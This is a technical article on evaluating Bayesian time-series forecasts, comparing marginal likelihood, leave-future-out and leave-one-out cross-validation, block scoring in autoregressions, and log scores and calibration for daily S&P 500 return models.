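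Fong and Holmes (2019) show in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that this can change which model scores highest. They simulated 100 observations around a straight line and compared a constant, a straight line and a quadratic curve. The table gives the log marginal likelihood and a score that starts only after the model has been trained on ten observations, averaged over random choices of those ten and rescaled to 100 observations.

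| Prior standard deviation of the slope and curvature | Score | Constant | Straight line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log marginal likelihood | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 100 | Log marginal likelihood | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 1 | After ten observations | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| 100 | After ten observations | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood is highest for the constant, which is the wrong model. Making the prior 100 times wider lowers the log marginal likelihood by roughly log 100 = 4.6 for each coefficient the prior applies to, so it falls by 4.55 for the straight line and 9.13 for the quadratic. Widening the prior further can make this penalty arbitrarily large. After ten observations, the straight line scores highest under both priors.

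Fong and Holmes also prove that, for data whose order carries no information, the log marginal likelihood equals the sum of cross-validation scores for test sets of every size, from one observation to all of them. A tenth of the terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to include validation sets as large as the whole data set.

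### What a minimum history changes

With a minimum history, the score becomes

log p(y_L₊₁, …, y_N | y₁, …, y_L) = log p(y₁, …, y_N) − log p(y₁, …, y_L).

The subtraction removes the early forecasts. The marginal likelihood measures how well the model and its prior would have forecast the series from the start. With L = 20, the score measures how well the model forecasts once it has 20 observations, so the prior matters only as far as it still affects the posterior by then.

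Whether to include the early forecasts in the comparison depends on whether the evaluator wants to test the prior as well. If the prior records real knowledge, such as the range in which a lake's level can move, the early forecasts are a fair test of that knowledge. If the analyst chose a wide prior for convenience, the early forecasts mostly measure how wide it is. Fong and Holmes suggest leaving the early forecasts out of the model comparison and, if they are of interest, reporting them separately as an evaluation of the prior.

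Their proposal has a theoretical drawback. For data without a natural order, the log marginal likelihood is the only score of its type that gives the same total whatever order the observations arrive in, and a preparatory phase partly removes this property. The loss seems minor for a time series, because its order is fixed.

Fong and Holmes suggest starting the scoring after 10% or 50% of the data as reasonable defaults. Bürkner and colleagues started after the first 20 of 98 observations for Lake Huron and the first 100 of 827 for the cherry blossom. L, the number of observations before scoring starts, should be close to the shortest history on which anyone would use the model.

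### Forecasting without refitting

Exact evaluation requires 78 fits for the Lake Huron model and 727 for the cherry blossom model. Bürkner and colleagues reduce the number of fits with importance sampling, which reweights draws from one distribution so that they represent another. Each new observation changes the posterior only a little, so the old draws remain usable for a while if those that predicted the new data well get more weight.

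The algorithm for one-step forecasts works as follows.

1. Fit the model to the first L observations, draw S sets of parameters from the posterior and score the forecast of observation L + 1 exactly. Record the date of this fit as i* = L.
2. Move the origin forward by one, to i. For each draw, multiply the densities that it gave to observations i* + 1 to i. The product is the draw's raw importance ratio.
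3. Smooth the largest ratios, as described below, and record the diagnostic k.
4. If k is at most 0.7, average the draws' densities for observation i + 1, using the smoothed ratios as weights. The logarithm of this average is the score.
5. If k exceeds 0.7, refit the model to observations 1 to i, score the next forecast exactly and set i* = i.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the last observation has a score, and add up the scores.

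The product in step 2 follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior after i observations is proportional to the prior times the densities of all i observations. Dividing it by the posterior after i* observations cancels the prior and the first i* densities, which leaves only the densities of the new observations.

For example, suppose last year's value has densities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 under three draws. The draws' weights are then 0.125, 0.375 and 0.5. If this year's value has densities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 under the same draws, the weighted average is 0.1875 and the log score is −1.67. An unweighted average would have left out last year's evidence about the parameters.

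The paper's pseudocode doesn't update i* after a refit. Code that copies it literally would count some observations twice, because the next weights would include observations that the new posterior already contains. The code in a guide from Stan, a system for Bayesian modelling, updates i* correctly.

### Pareto smoothing and the 0.7 threshold

As new observations accumulate, a few draws can end up with almost all the weight, and the average then depends on which values those draws happened to take. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, stabilise the average by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios. They use the top 20% of the ratios or the top 3√S, whichever is fewer, where S is the number of draws. With 4,000 draws, that is 189 ratios. They then replace each of these ratios with the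 value expected at its rank under the fitted distribution. This introduces a small bias but makes the average much less erratic.

The fitted distribution's shape parameter, k, measures how heavy the tail is. If k is below 0.5, the ratios have a finite variance, and the error of an ordinary weighted average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, S. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 100 times as many draws. If k is between 0.5 and 1, the error shrinks in proportion to S^(k−1). Cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,200 times as many draws at k = 0.7 and ten billion times as many at k = 0.9. In experiments, smoothing gave reliable results up to a k of about 0.7, above which a refit is the better choice.

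The algorithm's forward direction also matters. A posterior from fewer observations is usually wider than the one it has to approximate, so its draws cover the right region. Bürkner and colleagues also tried starting from a fit to the whole series and working backwards, which means using draws from a narrow distribution to approximate a wider one. For their most complex simulated model, at a threshold of 0.7, working backwards raised refits from 2% of observations to 8%, and it needed a stricter threshold to avoid a small bias.

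### Simulations and the two series

Bürkner and colleagues simulated series of 200 observations from six models. The models had no trend, a straight trend or a curved one, each with and without dependence on the two previous errors. They ran 100 trials per model and set L to 25. The approximate scores were close to the exact ones, without visible bias, and the algorithm refitted the model at no more than 3% of observations on average. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 hardly changed the results.

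In every trial the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. The simulations are therefore a poor guide to how many refits would be needed if the model were badly wrong or the series changed suddenly. The number would probably rise, because a surprising observation shifts the posterior more. The diagnostic should catch most such cases, though this would use up some of the time saved.

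The model for Lake Huron is an autoregression with four lags. The lake's level, measured in feet from 1875 to 1972, depends strongly on its values in earlier years and drifts downwards. The model for Kyoto fits a smooth curve to the blossom dates. The Kyoto records begin in the ninth century and have gaps, so a one-step forecast is for the next recorded year, which may not be the next calendar year.

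| | Lake Huron | Cherry blossom |
|---|---|---|
| One-step forecasts scored | 78 | 727 |
| Leave-future-out score, exact | −93.48 | −2345.7 |
| Leave-future-out score, approximate | −93.62 | −2344.9 |
| Leave-one-out score | −88.9 | −2340.3 |
| Refits after the first fit | 3 | 6 |

The approximation errors total 0.14 for the lake and 0.8 for the cherry blossom, or less than 0.002 per forecast. Counting the first fit, the approximation took four fits instead of 78 for the lake and seven instead of 727 for the cherry blossom. Since fitting takes almost all the computing time, this should make the evaluation roughly 20 times faster for the lake and 100 times faster for the cherry blossom. The same weights also work for longer horizons, although the approximation was less accurate when Bürkner and colleagues scored four steps together.

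The totals are easier to understand as typical errors. A well-calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation d has an expected log score of −1.42 − log d. The exact scores average −1.20 per forecast for the lake and −3.23 for the blossom, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.8 feet and 6.1 days.

Stan's guide repeats the Lake Huron analysis with current software and reports an exact score of −92.31 and an approximate score of −92.44, which required only one refit after the first fit. The approximation error is again about 0.1, but the exact score has changed by 1.2, probably because the prior is different or the model is formulated slightly differently. Such choices can evidently affect the score more than the approximation does, so evaluators should report them with the score.

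### Why leave-one-out is too optimistic

Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model to every observation except the one it scores. It takes even less computation than the leave-future-out version, because with Pareto smoothing it usually needs only one fit to the full series. Some researchers probably used it on time series for that reason before a fast alternative existed. In the simulations, it overestimated one-step accuracy for every model except the constant one, and most of all for models with a trend.

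Later observations can help a leave-one-out forecast directly, as Wednesday's value helped to fill in Tuesday's in the earlier random-walk example. Liu and Rue (2024), in *Leave-Group-Out Cross-Validation for Latent Gaussian Models*, therefore describe leave-one-out cross-validation as a test of interpolation. Suppose each year's deviation from the mean is 0.8 times the previous year's plus independent noise. Knowing the years on both sides then reduces the error variance to 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 of what it would be if only the earlier years were known. That raises the expected log score by 0.25 a year, or 19 over 78 years.

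The excess for Lake Huron is only 4.6 because Stan's code scores each year using the parameters and the levels of earlier years. Later years can therefore affect the score only by improving the parameter estimates. Every leave-one-out forecast uses parameters estimated from 97 years of data, while the leave-future-out forecasts start with 20 years and reach 97 only at the end.

Part of this advantage is legitimate. As a rough rule, estimating d parameters from n observations lowers the log score by d/(2n) per forecast. The lake model has six parameters, so the shorter histories account for a difference of about 2.4 over the 78 forecasts. Someone forecasting the level in 1973 would have 98 years of data, so the leave-future-out score is too pessimistic for them in this respect. The rest of the gap may come from the downward drift, since parameters fitted to the whole period reflect a decline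 that a forecaster in 1900 could not have known about.

The Kyoto model does let later years directly improve the prediction for a missing year, because leave-one-out fits the curve to data on both sides of that year, while a forecaster has to extend the curve beyond the data. The excess is still only 0.007 per forecast. Blossom dates scatter by about six days around the curve, so knowing the curve more precisely helps little. The total may hide larger errors in recent decades, when the trees have tended to blossom much earlier.

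The excess can affect the choice between models because it differs between them. In the simulations it was absent for the constant model and largest for models with trends, so leave-one-out could favour a trend that forecasts badly. Vehtari considers leave-one-out valid for checking how observations scatter around the underlying level, and useful for comparing models when the biases cancel. It seems a reasonable first check, but a close comparison between a model with a trend and one without should be decided by a leave-future-out test.

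### How large a lead has to be

Bürkner and colleagues fitted only one model to each series, so their case studies test the approximation and do not choose between models. To choose between two models, an evaluator can apply the Diebold–Mariano test to their log scores. The sum of the n differences in log score has a standard error of √n times their standard deviation, before any correction for autocorrelation.

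Suppose a rival model for Lake Huron scored 0.1 higher per year on average, and the yearly differences had a standard deviation of 0.5. Its total lead would be 7.8 with a standard error of 4.4, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The standard error of a single model's score, 6.4 for leave-one-out in Stan's guide, is the wrong one to use for this comparison, because many of the same years will be hard to forecast with either model.

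Vehtari's rule of thumb is to treat any difference below 4 as small and to compare larger ones with their standard error. The rule comes from research on leave-one-out cross-validation and assumes more than 100 observations and models that are not badly wrong, so it is only a rough guide for 78 forecasts.

Vehtari's rule may seem cautious to a reader used to Bayes factors. If two models are equally plausible beforehand, a lead of 4 in log marginal likelihood gives odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Those odds assume that one of the two models is true. Vehtari's rule allows for both being wrong and for a different run of years reversing a small lead. The more cautious reading seems right for forecasting, since few people believe that a lake's level depends on exactly four lags. Vehtari notes that Bayes factors can be more stable when the models are well specified and the data plentiful.

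Marginal likelihood and leave-future-out scores can rank models the same way. *A Bayesian Ensemble Projection of Climate Change and Technological Impacts* (Li, Kitsios and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of wheat yields in 40 countries. The model that gave each country its own error variance had a log marginal likelihood of 1,408, against 1,189 for the model with a shared variance. It also had the higher one-step leave-future-out score, 8.69 against 7.02.

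Li and colleagues' use of the marginal likelihood to choose the countries is less convincing. They started with the 15 largest producers and kept each further country only if adding it raised the log marginal likelihood. But log scores can rank models only on the same observations in the same units, and adding a country adds data. The total rises whenever the new data have a joint density above 1, which depends on the units. If annual yield changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, a well-calibrated forecast has an average log score of about 0.9, which raises the total. If the same changes are expressed in percent, their standard deviation is 10 and the forecast's average log score is about −3.7, which lowers the total.

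### Faster methods since

Vehtari and colleagues now set the threshold at the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀ S, where S is the number of draws. This gives 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 from about 2,200 upwards. An evaluation with few draws should therefore refit the model more often than the original algorithm did.

*Adaptive sequential Monte Carlo for structured cross validation in Bayesian hierarchical models* (2025) describes an alternative to a full refit when the old draws are too far from the new posterior. The method moves the draws through intermediate distributions and uses MCMC only where reweighting is not enough. In a test that left out one county at a time, it was faster than rerunning MCMC for every county. Where no intermediate distribution was needed, it reduced to Pareto smoothing.

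Smoothing may have limited benefit inside such methods. Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026) found in *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* that it added very little when they could make the intermediate steps as small as they liked. They point out that cross-validation differs because its steps depend on whole observations.

Liu and Rue avoid refitting for a large class of models by adjusting the posterior directly, and their method is part of the R-INLA software. For a simple time series, the method removes the target and its nearest neighbours on both sides. This makes prediction harder than in leave-one-out, but the model is still fitted to later data, so the method does not replace a rolling-origin test.

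Exact evaluation has also become more practical. Cooper, Vehtari and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov chain Monte Carlo*, run the fits for all the data splits at the same time on parallel hardware. According to Vehtari, this can take about as long as a single fit. An evaluator with such hardware could run all 78 Lake Huron fits instead of using the approximation.

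## Simulated autoregressions: how long the scored block should be

The main Lake Huron test scored one year at a time, but an evaluator can also hold out several years and score them together. For an exact Bayesian model that uses all the data before each block, block length does not change the total log score. A block's joint score is the joint log density of its observations, which by the chain rule equals the sum of their one-step log scores. Dividing 60 test months into 60 blocks of one month, 15 of four or five of twelve only changes how the same 60 one-step scores are grouped.

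Block length does matter if the forecaster freezes the parameters within a block, if the evaluator scores the members separately, or if the blocks overlap.

### Frozen parameters

Suppose a posterior consists of two draws. The first gives a density of 0.4 to each of the next two observations, and the second gives 0.1 to each. The exact joint density is the average of the two products, (0.16 + 0.01)/2 = 0.085, with logarithm −2.47. This calculation includes updating within the block, because the first observation favours the first draw, which then gets more weight in the forecast of the second.

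A forecaster who keeps the draws at equal weight until the next refit assigns a density of 0.25 to each of the two observations. The product is 0.0625 and the log score is −2.77. With frozen parameters, the block length is the refitting interval, so a longer block tests the model with older parameters.

### Joint and pointwise scores

The pointwise score of a block is the sum of the separate log densities of its values, all forecast from the same origin. For example, suppose each value in an autoregression is 0.8 times the previous one plus a normal shock with variance 1. The last observed value is 0, and the next two values are both 1.

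The forecast of the first value has mean 0 and variance 1, and its log score is −1.42. The joint score uses a forecast of the second value given the observed first one, with mean 0.8 and variance 1. This forecast scores −0.94, for a total of −2.36. The pointwise score uses a forecast of the second value made at the origin, with mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. This forecast scores −1.47, for a total of −2.89.

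If the second value had been −1 instead of 1, the pointwise score would still be −2.89, because −1 and 1 are equally far from the forecast mean of 0. The joint score would fall to −3.96, because a jump from 1 to −1 is unlikely in a series that tends to stay near its previous value.

The pointwise score measures how well the model forecasts each date separately, which suits someone who needs a forecast for a particular day next week. The joint score measures how well it forecasts the whole path, which matters for totals such as the water that will flow into a reservoir over two months. In the example, the sum of the next two values has a standard deviation of 2.06. Treating the two forecasts as independent gives 1.62, which would underestimate the risk of two dry months in a row.

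With known parameters, the expected scores per observation are:

| Block length | Joint | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.42 |
| 2 | −1.42 | −1.54 |
| 4 | −1.42 | −1.68 |
| 12 | −1.42 | −1.83 |

The pointwise score falls because longer blocks contain more distant forecasts. Two pointwise results are therefore comparable only if their blocks have the same length.

### Choosing regressors in a persistent series

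In *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, Cooper, Simpson and colleagues tested whether the type of score affects which model is selected. Exogenous regressors are outside variables, such as temperature in a model of electricity demand. In the simulations, their values were known throughout.

Each simulated value depended on the two previous values, a constant, two outside variables and random noise. Model A used one previous value, the constant and the first outside variable. Model B left out that variable. Both models were incomplete, but A was closer to the true process. The first outside variable had a coefficient of 2 in the easy version of the test and ½ in the hard version.

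The researchers varied the dependence on past values from none to strong. At the strongest setting, the two lags had coefficients of 0.75 and 0.2, which gives neighbouring values a correlation of about 0.94. They compared A and B on 500 simulated series, using cross-validation with ten contiguous test blocks and scoring every block both ways.

When the observations were independent, the two scores performed about equally well. As dependence increased in the hard version, the pointwise difference between the models became much more variable and shifted towards B, while the joint difference hardly changed. In the easy version the pointwise score also became more variable, but A's lead was large enough that this rarely affected the choice.

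A second experiment fixed the autoregressive coefficients and the noise variance at the best values for each model. This let Cooper, Simpson and colleagues directly calculate the probability of choosing the worse model. With 100 observations in the hard version, both pointwise and joint methods almost always chose the better model except under very strong dependence. At the strongest dependence, pointwise methods chose the worse model almost 100% of the time, while joint methods did nearly as well as on independent data. Scoring the same blocks both ways confirmed that the type of score caused the difference.

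Variability probably increases because neighbouring pointwise errors share many shocks, so they do not average out. The researchers connect the shift towards B to cross-validation's known preference for simple models when data are scarce. But the smaller estimation samples in cross-validation can't be the whole reason, because the pointwise score shifted in the same way when they calculated its expected value from the true process, without holding out any data.

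"Worse" here means worse by the joint score, the study's standard. Someone who needs only separate forecasts for distant dates might reasonably use the pointwise score, even if it favours B. The result matters most to an analyst who wants to know whether an outside variable belongs in the model.

It also doesn't apply directly to the one-step Lake Huron test. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues list leave-future-out cross-validation among the simple pointwise methods, but if each one-step forecast uses the observed past, the scores add up to a joint score by the chain rule. The danger they describe comes from scoring several values separately without using the observed values in between.

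Cooper, Vehtari and Forbes (2025), in *Joint leave-group-out cross-validation in Bayesian spatial models*, found a similar pattern in data from neighbouring places. Joint scoring made the results less variable and model choice more reliable, especially when spatial dependence was strong and the models differed only slightly.

### Block and gap lengths in the simulations

The simulations of hv-blocked cross-validation varied the length of the test block and of the gaps on either side. The rate of wrong model choices was U-shaped in both lengths. By far the most important thing was making the block long enough to capture how the series moves over time. Beyond that point, longer blocks and gaps led to more wrong choices because they left less data for fitting. The best lengths depend on the series, so these results are more useful for avoiding extremes than for setting defaults.

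Leave-future-out tests chose the worse model substantially more often than methods that also fitted the model to later data. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues attribute this to the smaller estimation samples, and they doubt that excluding all later data is usually the best way to choose a model. But their simulated processes never changed, so the experiment can't measure the advantage that tests in time order had on real series that changed over time.

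The researchers also calculated how long a series must be for the probability of a wrong choice to fall below 1%. Under strong dependence, pointwise methods needed longer series than joint ones, and the difference was greatest in the hard version.

They recommend checking each model first, including for autocorrelation in its residuals. If dependence is weak and a pointwise method clearly favours one model, the analyst can accept that result. Otherwise they advise scoring blocks jointly, even if the model will later make only one-step forecasts.

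Joint scoring takes more computation in ordinary cross-validation because removing a whole block can change the posterior so much that importance sampling fails and the analyst has to refit the model. A forward-moving test avoids this problem because its importance weights do not depend on the block length.

### Checking the published four-step totals

Bürkner and colleagues also scored the Lake Huron and Kyoto cherry blossom series in blocks of four observations, moving the origin forward by one each time. The blocks overlap, so most observations appear in four of them. Lake Huron has 75 blocks covering 78 years. The three years at each end appear in one, two and three blocks, counting inward, and the other 72 years appear in four.

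The exact joint score of each four-year block is the sum of its four one-step scores, so the four-step total equals the sum of all the one-step scores, each weighted by the number of blocks that contain its year. No year is in more than four blocks, so if every one-step score is negative, the four-step total can't be lower than four times the one-step total.

| | Lake Huron, original | Lake Huron, Stan's guide | Cherry blossom |
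|---|---|---|---|
| One-step total, exact | −93.48 | −92.31 | −2345.7 |
| Four times the one-step total | −373.9 | −369.2 | −9382.8 |
| Four-step total, exact | −411.41 | −405.52 | −9348.3 |
| Four-step total, approximate | −412.78 | −409.08 | −9345.5 |

The Lake Huron total is 37.5 below the minimum, so it can't be the exact joint score if every one-step score is negative. They almost certainly all are, because a normal forecast can have a positive log score only if its standard deviation is below 0.4 feet, and the lake forecasts have a typical standard deviation of about 0.8 feet. The six years at the ends of the test period could explain the shortfall only if their weighted average log score were +3.1. Even a perfectly centred normal forecast would need a standard deviation of about 0.02 feet to score that high.

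The rerun in Stan's guide also fails the check, by 36.3. The cherry blossom total passes, and it implies a plausible weighted average score of about −2.9 for the six observations at the ends of the test, compared with −3.2 for the whole series.

### How the code treats lagged values

Bürkner and colleagues define the four-step score as a joint density, so the Lake Huron total should pass the check. Their pseudocode calls a function to score each block but does not show how that function handles lagged values, the earlier levels that the autoregression uses as inputs. Stan's guide has working code for the same analysis. For each posterior draw, the code adds up the log densities of the next four levels, then averages the joint densities over the draws. This gives the exact joint score only if the forecast for each year after the first uses the observed levels of the earlier years in the block.

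The code calculates these densities with brms, an R package that fits Bayesian models through Stan, and labels the four years as out of sample. According to the package's documentation, this label is needed only for models that predict from earlier values of the series. The documentation doesn't specify whether brms treats the labelled values as missing. The source code does show that when a value is missing in an autoregression, brms simulates one from the model and uses it as an input to later forecasts.

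If brms treats the four levels as missing, it forecasts the second year from a simulated first year instead of the observed one. In the example with values 0, 1 and 1, averaging over many simulated first values gives the second forecast a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.64. The total is then the pointwise score of −2.89 instead of the intended joint score of −2.36. In blocks of more than two values, the result can differ from both scores, because the later values within each simulated path are linked.

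Several facts fit this explanation. The cherry blossom model fits a curve without using lagged values, and its total passes the check. Stan's guide attributes the larger approximation errors in the four-step Lake Huron test to forecasts that depend on "other predicted values", but an exact joint score would use the observed values. The size of the discrepancy is also plausible. If the years at the ends of the test had average scores, the exact total for Lake Huron would be about −360, which is about 52 higher than the published total. In an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.8, replacing joint scores with pointwise ones would lower the expected total for 75 four-year blocks by 77.

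Simulated lagged values are therefore the likely cause, but the pseudocode and documentation do not prove it. To help settle the question, the evaluator can fix the coefficient at 0.8 and the variance at 1, enter the values 0, 1 and 1, and see whether the code returns −2.36 or −2.89. This test is worth running before using any software to score blocks from an autoregression. The problem would not affect one-step scores, because all their lagged values lie before the origin.

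### Setting the length

Like the horizon, the block length should follow from the decision that depends on the forecast. If a retailer needs a separate forecast for each of the next four weeks, the evaluator should score each horizon separately, up to four weeks. If the retailer places one order for all four weeks, total demand matters, so the evaluator can score the four weeks jointly or score the forecast distribution of the total. Scoring the total is closer to the decision, because a model can forecast the total well even if it gets the timing slightly wrong.

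If the retailer refits the model every thirteen weeks, the test also has to cover that whole cycle. The evaluator should move the origin through all thirteen weeks, keeping the parameters fixed and scoring four weeks ahead each time.

Longer blocks also leave fewer separate results. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) note in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that joint scoring gives only one log score per group of observations. Lake Huron's 78 test years contain 19 separate blocks of four years, but only six blocks of twelve. Bürkner and colleagues suggest calculating the standard error for forecasts M steps ahead from only every Mth score, and they describe these scores as independent. This removes the overlap between blocks, but the remaining scores can still be correlated if a model is wrong in the same way for many years.

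Longer blocks can help reveal such correlation. Suppose the yearly difference in log score between two models has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between two years' differences halves with each year separating them. Over 76 years, the total difference has a true standard error of 7.5. Treating the years as independent gives 4.4, while using 19 blocks of four years gives about 6.3. Blocks of twelve would come closer on average, but a standard error based on six blocks is uncertain by about 30%.

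About 20 separate blocks seems a reasonable minimum for a rough standard error. If the forecast horizon is too long to allow that many, the evaluator can estimate the average score from overlapping blocks, using the Diebold–Mariano test's correction for overlap. The number of refitting cycles also limits the test. With 60 test months and a model refitted once a year, there are 20 separate quarters but only five refitting cycles, so the test provides much more evidence about quarterly forecasts than about the effect of annual refitting.

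## Daily stock returns: what a lead in log score consists of

Daily stock returns give an evaluator thousands of forecasts to score, far more than the 78 years of Lake Huron data. But a few returns are many times larger than the rest, so the total log score can depend heavily on a handful of days. Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, compared five models of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005 by predictive likelihood. They also checked whether the forecast probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Each test revealed strengths and weaknesses in the models that the other did not.

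### Six models of the same returns

Geweke and Amisano published detailed scores in two companion papers, which cover six models:

- The constant normal model forecasts the same normal distribution every day until the next refit.
- GARCH also uses a normal distribution, but its variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared forecast error. A large move in either direction therefore widens the next forecast.
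- EGARCH is similar, but a fall and a rise of the same size can have different effects on the variance.
- t-GARCH replaces GARCH's normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which gives more probability to extreme returns.
- The stochastic volatility model lets the variance follow its own random path instead of calculating it from past returns.
- The Markov mixture model assumes that the market switches between hidden states, each with its own blend of normal distributions. The version in the table has five states with five normal distributions each.

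In *Optimal Prediction Pools* (2009), Geweke and Amisano refitted every model each day on the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years, and forecast the next day's return, which gave 7,324 forecasts per model. In *Hierarchical Markov Normal Mixture Models with Applications to Financial Asset Returns* (2007), they also tried an expanding window that began in 1972. The table gives the total log scores from the 2007 paper.

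| Model | Sliding window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| Constant normal | −10,570.8 | −10,477.0 |
| GARCH | −9,574.4 | −9,523.0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.4 | −9,476.9 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,462.2 | −9,382.8 |
| Markov mixture | −9,332.8 | −9,094.3 |
| t-GARCH | −9,317.5 | −9,327.3 |

With the sliding window, t-GARCH beat GARCH by 256.9 in log score over 29 years, or 0.035 per day. This very large total comes from a small daily advantage, as t-GARCH typically gave the actual return a density 3.6% higher than GARCH did.

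Which model scores higher depends on the window. t-GARCH's log score is 15.3 higher than the mixture model's with the sliding window but 233.0 lower with the expanding one. The mixture model has about 90 parameters, so it probably benefits more from a long history. Geweke and Amisano also take its improvement with the expanding window as evidence that the model is stable, because old data would tend to worsen the forecasts of a model whose best parameter values kept changing.

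### What the 1987 crash contributed

On Friday, 16 October 1987, the S&P 500 fell 5.16%, its largest one-day fall since 1962. On Monday it fell 20.47%. The closing levels in Schwert (1989), *Stock Volatility and the Crash of '87*, show that 20.47% is the ordinary percentage fall and that the log return was −22.9%, though Geweke and Amisano call both days' figures log returns. They scored every model on the same figure, so the difference should hardly affect the ranking.

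Chandrashekaran (1998) calculated that Monday's fall was roughly a 20-standard-deviation event under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.96%, which was typical of the previous two decades. Its probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹. A constant normal forecast with that standard deviation would have a log score of about −230 for that day.

The models with a changing variance did better because Friday's fall had already widened their forecasts for Monday. Suppose GARCH and t-GARCH both had a standard deviation of 2%, and t-GARCH's Student-t distribution had five degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy its tails are. GARCH would then score −54 for Monday and t-GARCH −12. The difference of 42 is about a sixth of t-GARCH's total lead over GARCH. If both standard deviations were 3%, the difference would be only 15. On these assumptions t-GARCH would have beaten GARCH comfortably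 without the crash, but its lead over the mixture model is only 15.3, so one day's scores could determine which of those two ranks higher.

Geweke and Amisano report that the middle 90% of the mixture model's forecast for the next trading day spanned 3.6 percentage points on Thursday evening and 12.5 points on Friday evening. Friday's forecast gave a probability of 1.85% to a fall at least as large as Monday's. The published percentiles imply a log score of roughly −6 to −8 for Monday, far better than a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 2% or 3% could achieve.

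However, the same forecast gave about a 2% probability to a rise or fall of more than 50% in one day. After Monday, the middle 90% of the forecast spanned 57 points, and the forecasts took about 100 trading days to return to their usual width. Forecasts that are too wide lower the score on every quieter day, so over the following months the mixture model probably lost some of what it had gained from the crash.

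### Reading a plot of cumulative differences

To see when one model gained its lead over another, the evaluator can plot the running total of the daily differences in log score:

D(t) = Σ [log p_A(y_s) − log p_B(y_s)], for all days s up to t.

The line rises when model A forecasts better and falls when model B does. A steady slope means a regular advantage, and a vertical jump comes from a single day. The change in height between two dates is the lead A gained between them, so the slope matters more than whether the line is above zero.

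The same final lead in log score can accumulate in very different ways. Suppose model A finishes 19 points ahead of model B after 7,324 days. A could gain 0.0026 every day, which makes the plot of its cumulative lead a straight line. It could also lose 0.0031 on every day but one and gain 42 on the day of a crash, in which case B forecasts better on 7,323 of the 7,324 days but has the lower total score.

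In the second case the standard error of the total lead is about 42, more than twice the lead, so a Diebold–Mariano test would find no significant difference. The plot shows why, and it also raises the question of whether the forecaster needs a model for ordinary days or for crashes.

### From a lead to odds

A lead of 5 in total log score converts to odds of e⁵, or about 148 to 1, in the same way as a log Bayes factor. If the prior odds were equal and one of the two models were certainly true, the leading model would have a probability of 99.3%.

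Such odds are very sensitive to small errors in the scores. For ten-year bonds, with an expanding window, t-GARCH led the best mixture model by 5.1, which gives odds of about 160 to 1, but Geweke and Amisano regard this difference as within their simulation error. Their two papers also report scores for the five-state mixture model on S&P 500 returns that differ by 3.8, probably for the same reason. A difference that size changes the odds by a factor of 45.

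More fundamentally, both models may be wrong. In an example from *Optimal Prediction Pools*, each value in a series is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is 1 if the previous value was positive and −1 if it was negative. Both models treat the values as independent draws, one around a mean of 1 and the other around −1. At their best parameter values, they have the same expected log score, about −1.97 per observation.

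Positive and negative values come in runs, so the lead swings widely between the models. After 100 observations, its standard deviation is about 20. The odds exceed 148 to 1 in favour of one model or the other about four times in five, although both models are wrong and equally good. The likelihood ratio still shows which model has predicted this particular series better, but it is not evidence that that model is true.

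### Whether the probabilities are right

The best-scoring model may still forecast badly, so Geweke and Amisano also judge each model on its own, using the probability integral transform (PIT). For each day, they calculate the forecast probability of a return at or below the one that occurred. If the forecast is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, a return of −1.28 has a PIT value of 0.10.

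If the forecasts are correct, the PIT values are independent from one day to the next and spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% in each tenth of the range. Too many values in the outer tenths usually mean that the forecasts are too narrow. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

On S&P 500 returns, a four-state mixture model had a log score 210.6 higher with the expanding window than with the sliding one, but it was less well calibrated. With the sliding window, each tenth of the predictive distribution contained between 9.7% and 10.4% of the returns, which is within the range expected by chance. With the expanding window, the shares ranged from 9.0% to 11.0%. Results for the dollar-pound exchange rate showed the same conflict between log score and calibration, and Geweke and Amisano write that they do not understand it.

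A model can have a higher log score and worse calibration than another, because calibration does not measure how informative a forecast is. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a standard deviation of 1, half are turbulent, with a standard deviation of 3, and the type of day is known in advance. Model A does not use this information and forecasts the overall distribution of returns every day. Exactly 10% of returns fall in each tenth of its forecast distribution, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Model B uses the information but sets both standard deviations 10% too low, which puts 12.4% of returns in each outer tenth. B is less well calibrated, but its expected log score is 0.175 per day higher, enough for a lead of 5 in about 29 days.

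The mixture model also failed the independence check with both windows. The transformed PIT values had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.06 from one day to the next, several times what chance would produce in a sample of this size. When one day's return was higher than forecast, the next day's tended to be as well.

Counting returns by tenths treats an extreme day the same as any other day in its tenth, whereas the log score depends on the density the model assigned to that day's return. The crash of 19 October 1987 is one of more than 700 returns in the bottom tenth, so a model could pass this check while giving a crash almost no probability.

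Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, recommend the log score for comparing models that may all be wrong and the PIT for judging whether one model is adequate. They combined ten distributions with eight volatility models and tested all 80 combinations on daily S&P 500 and NASDAQ returns. GARCH with a normal distribution did clearly worse than models with skewed distributions and a slowly changing variance that responded differently to rises and falls.

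### Should rare days count so much?

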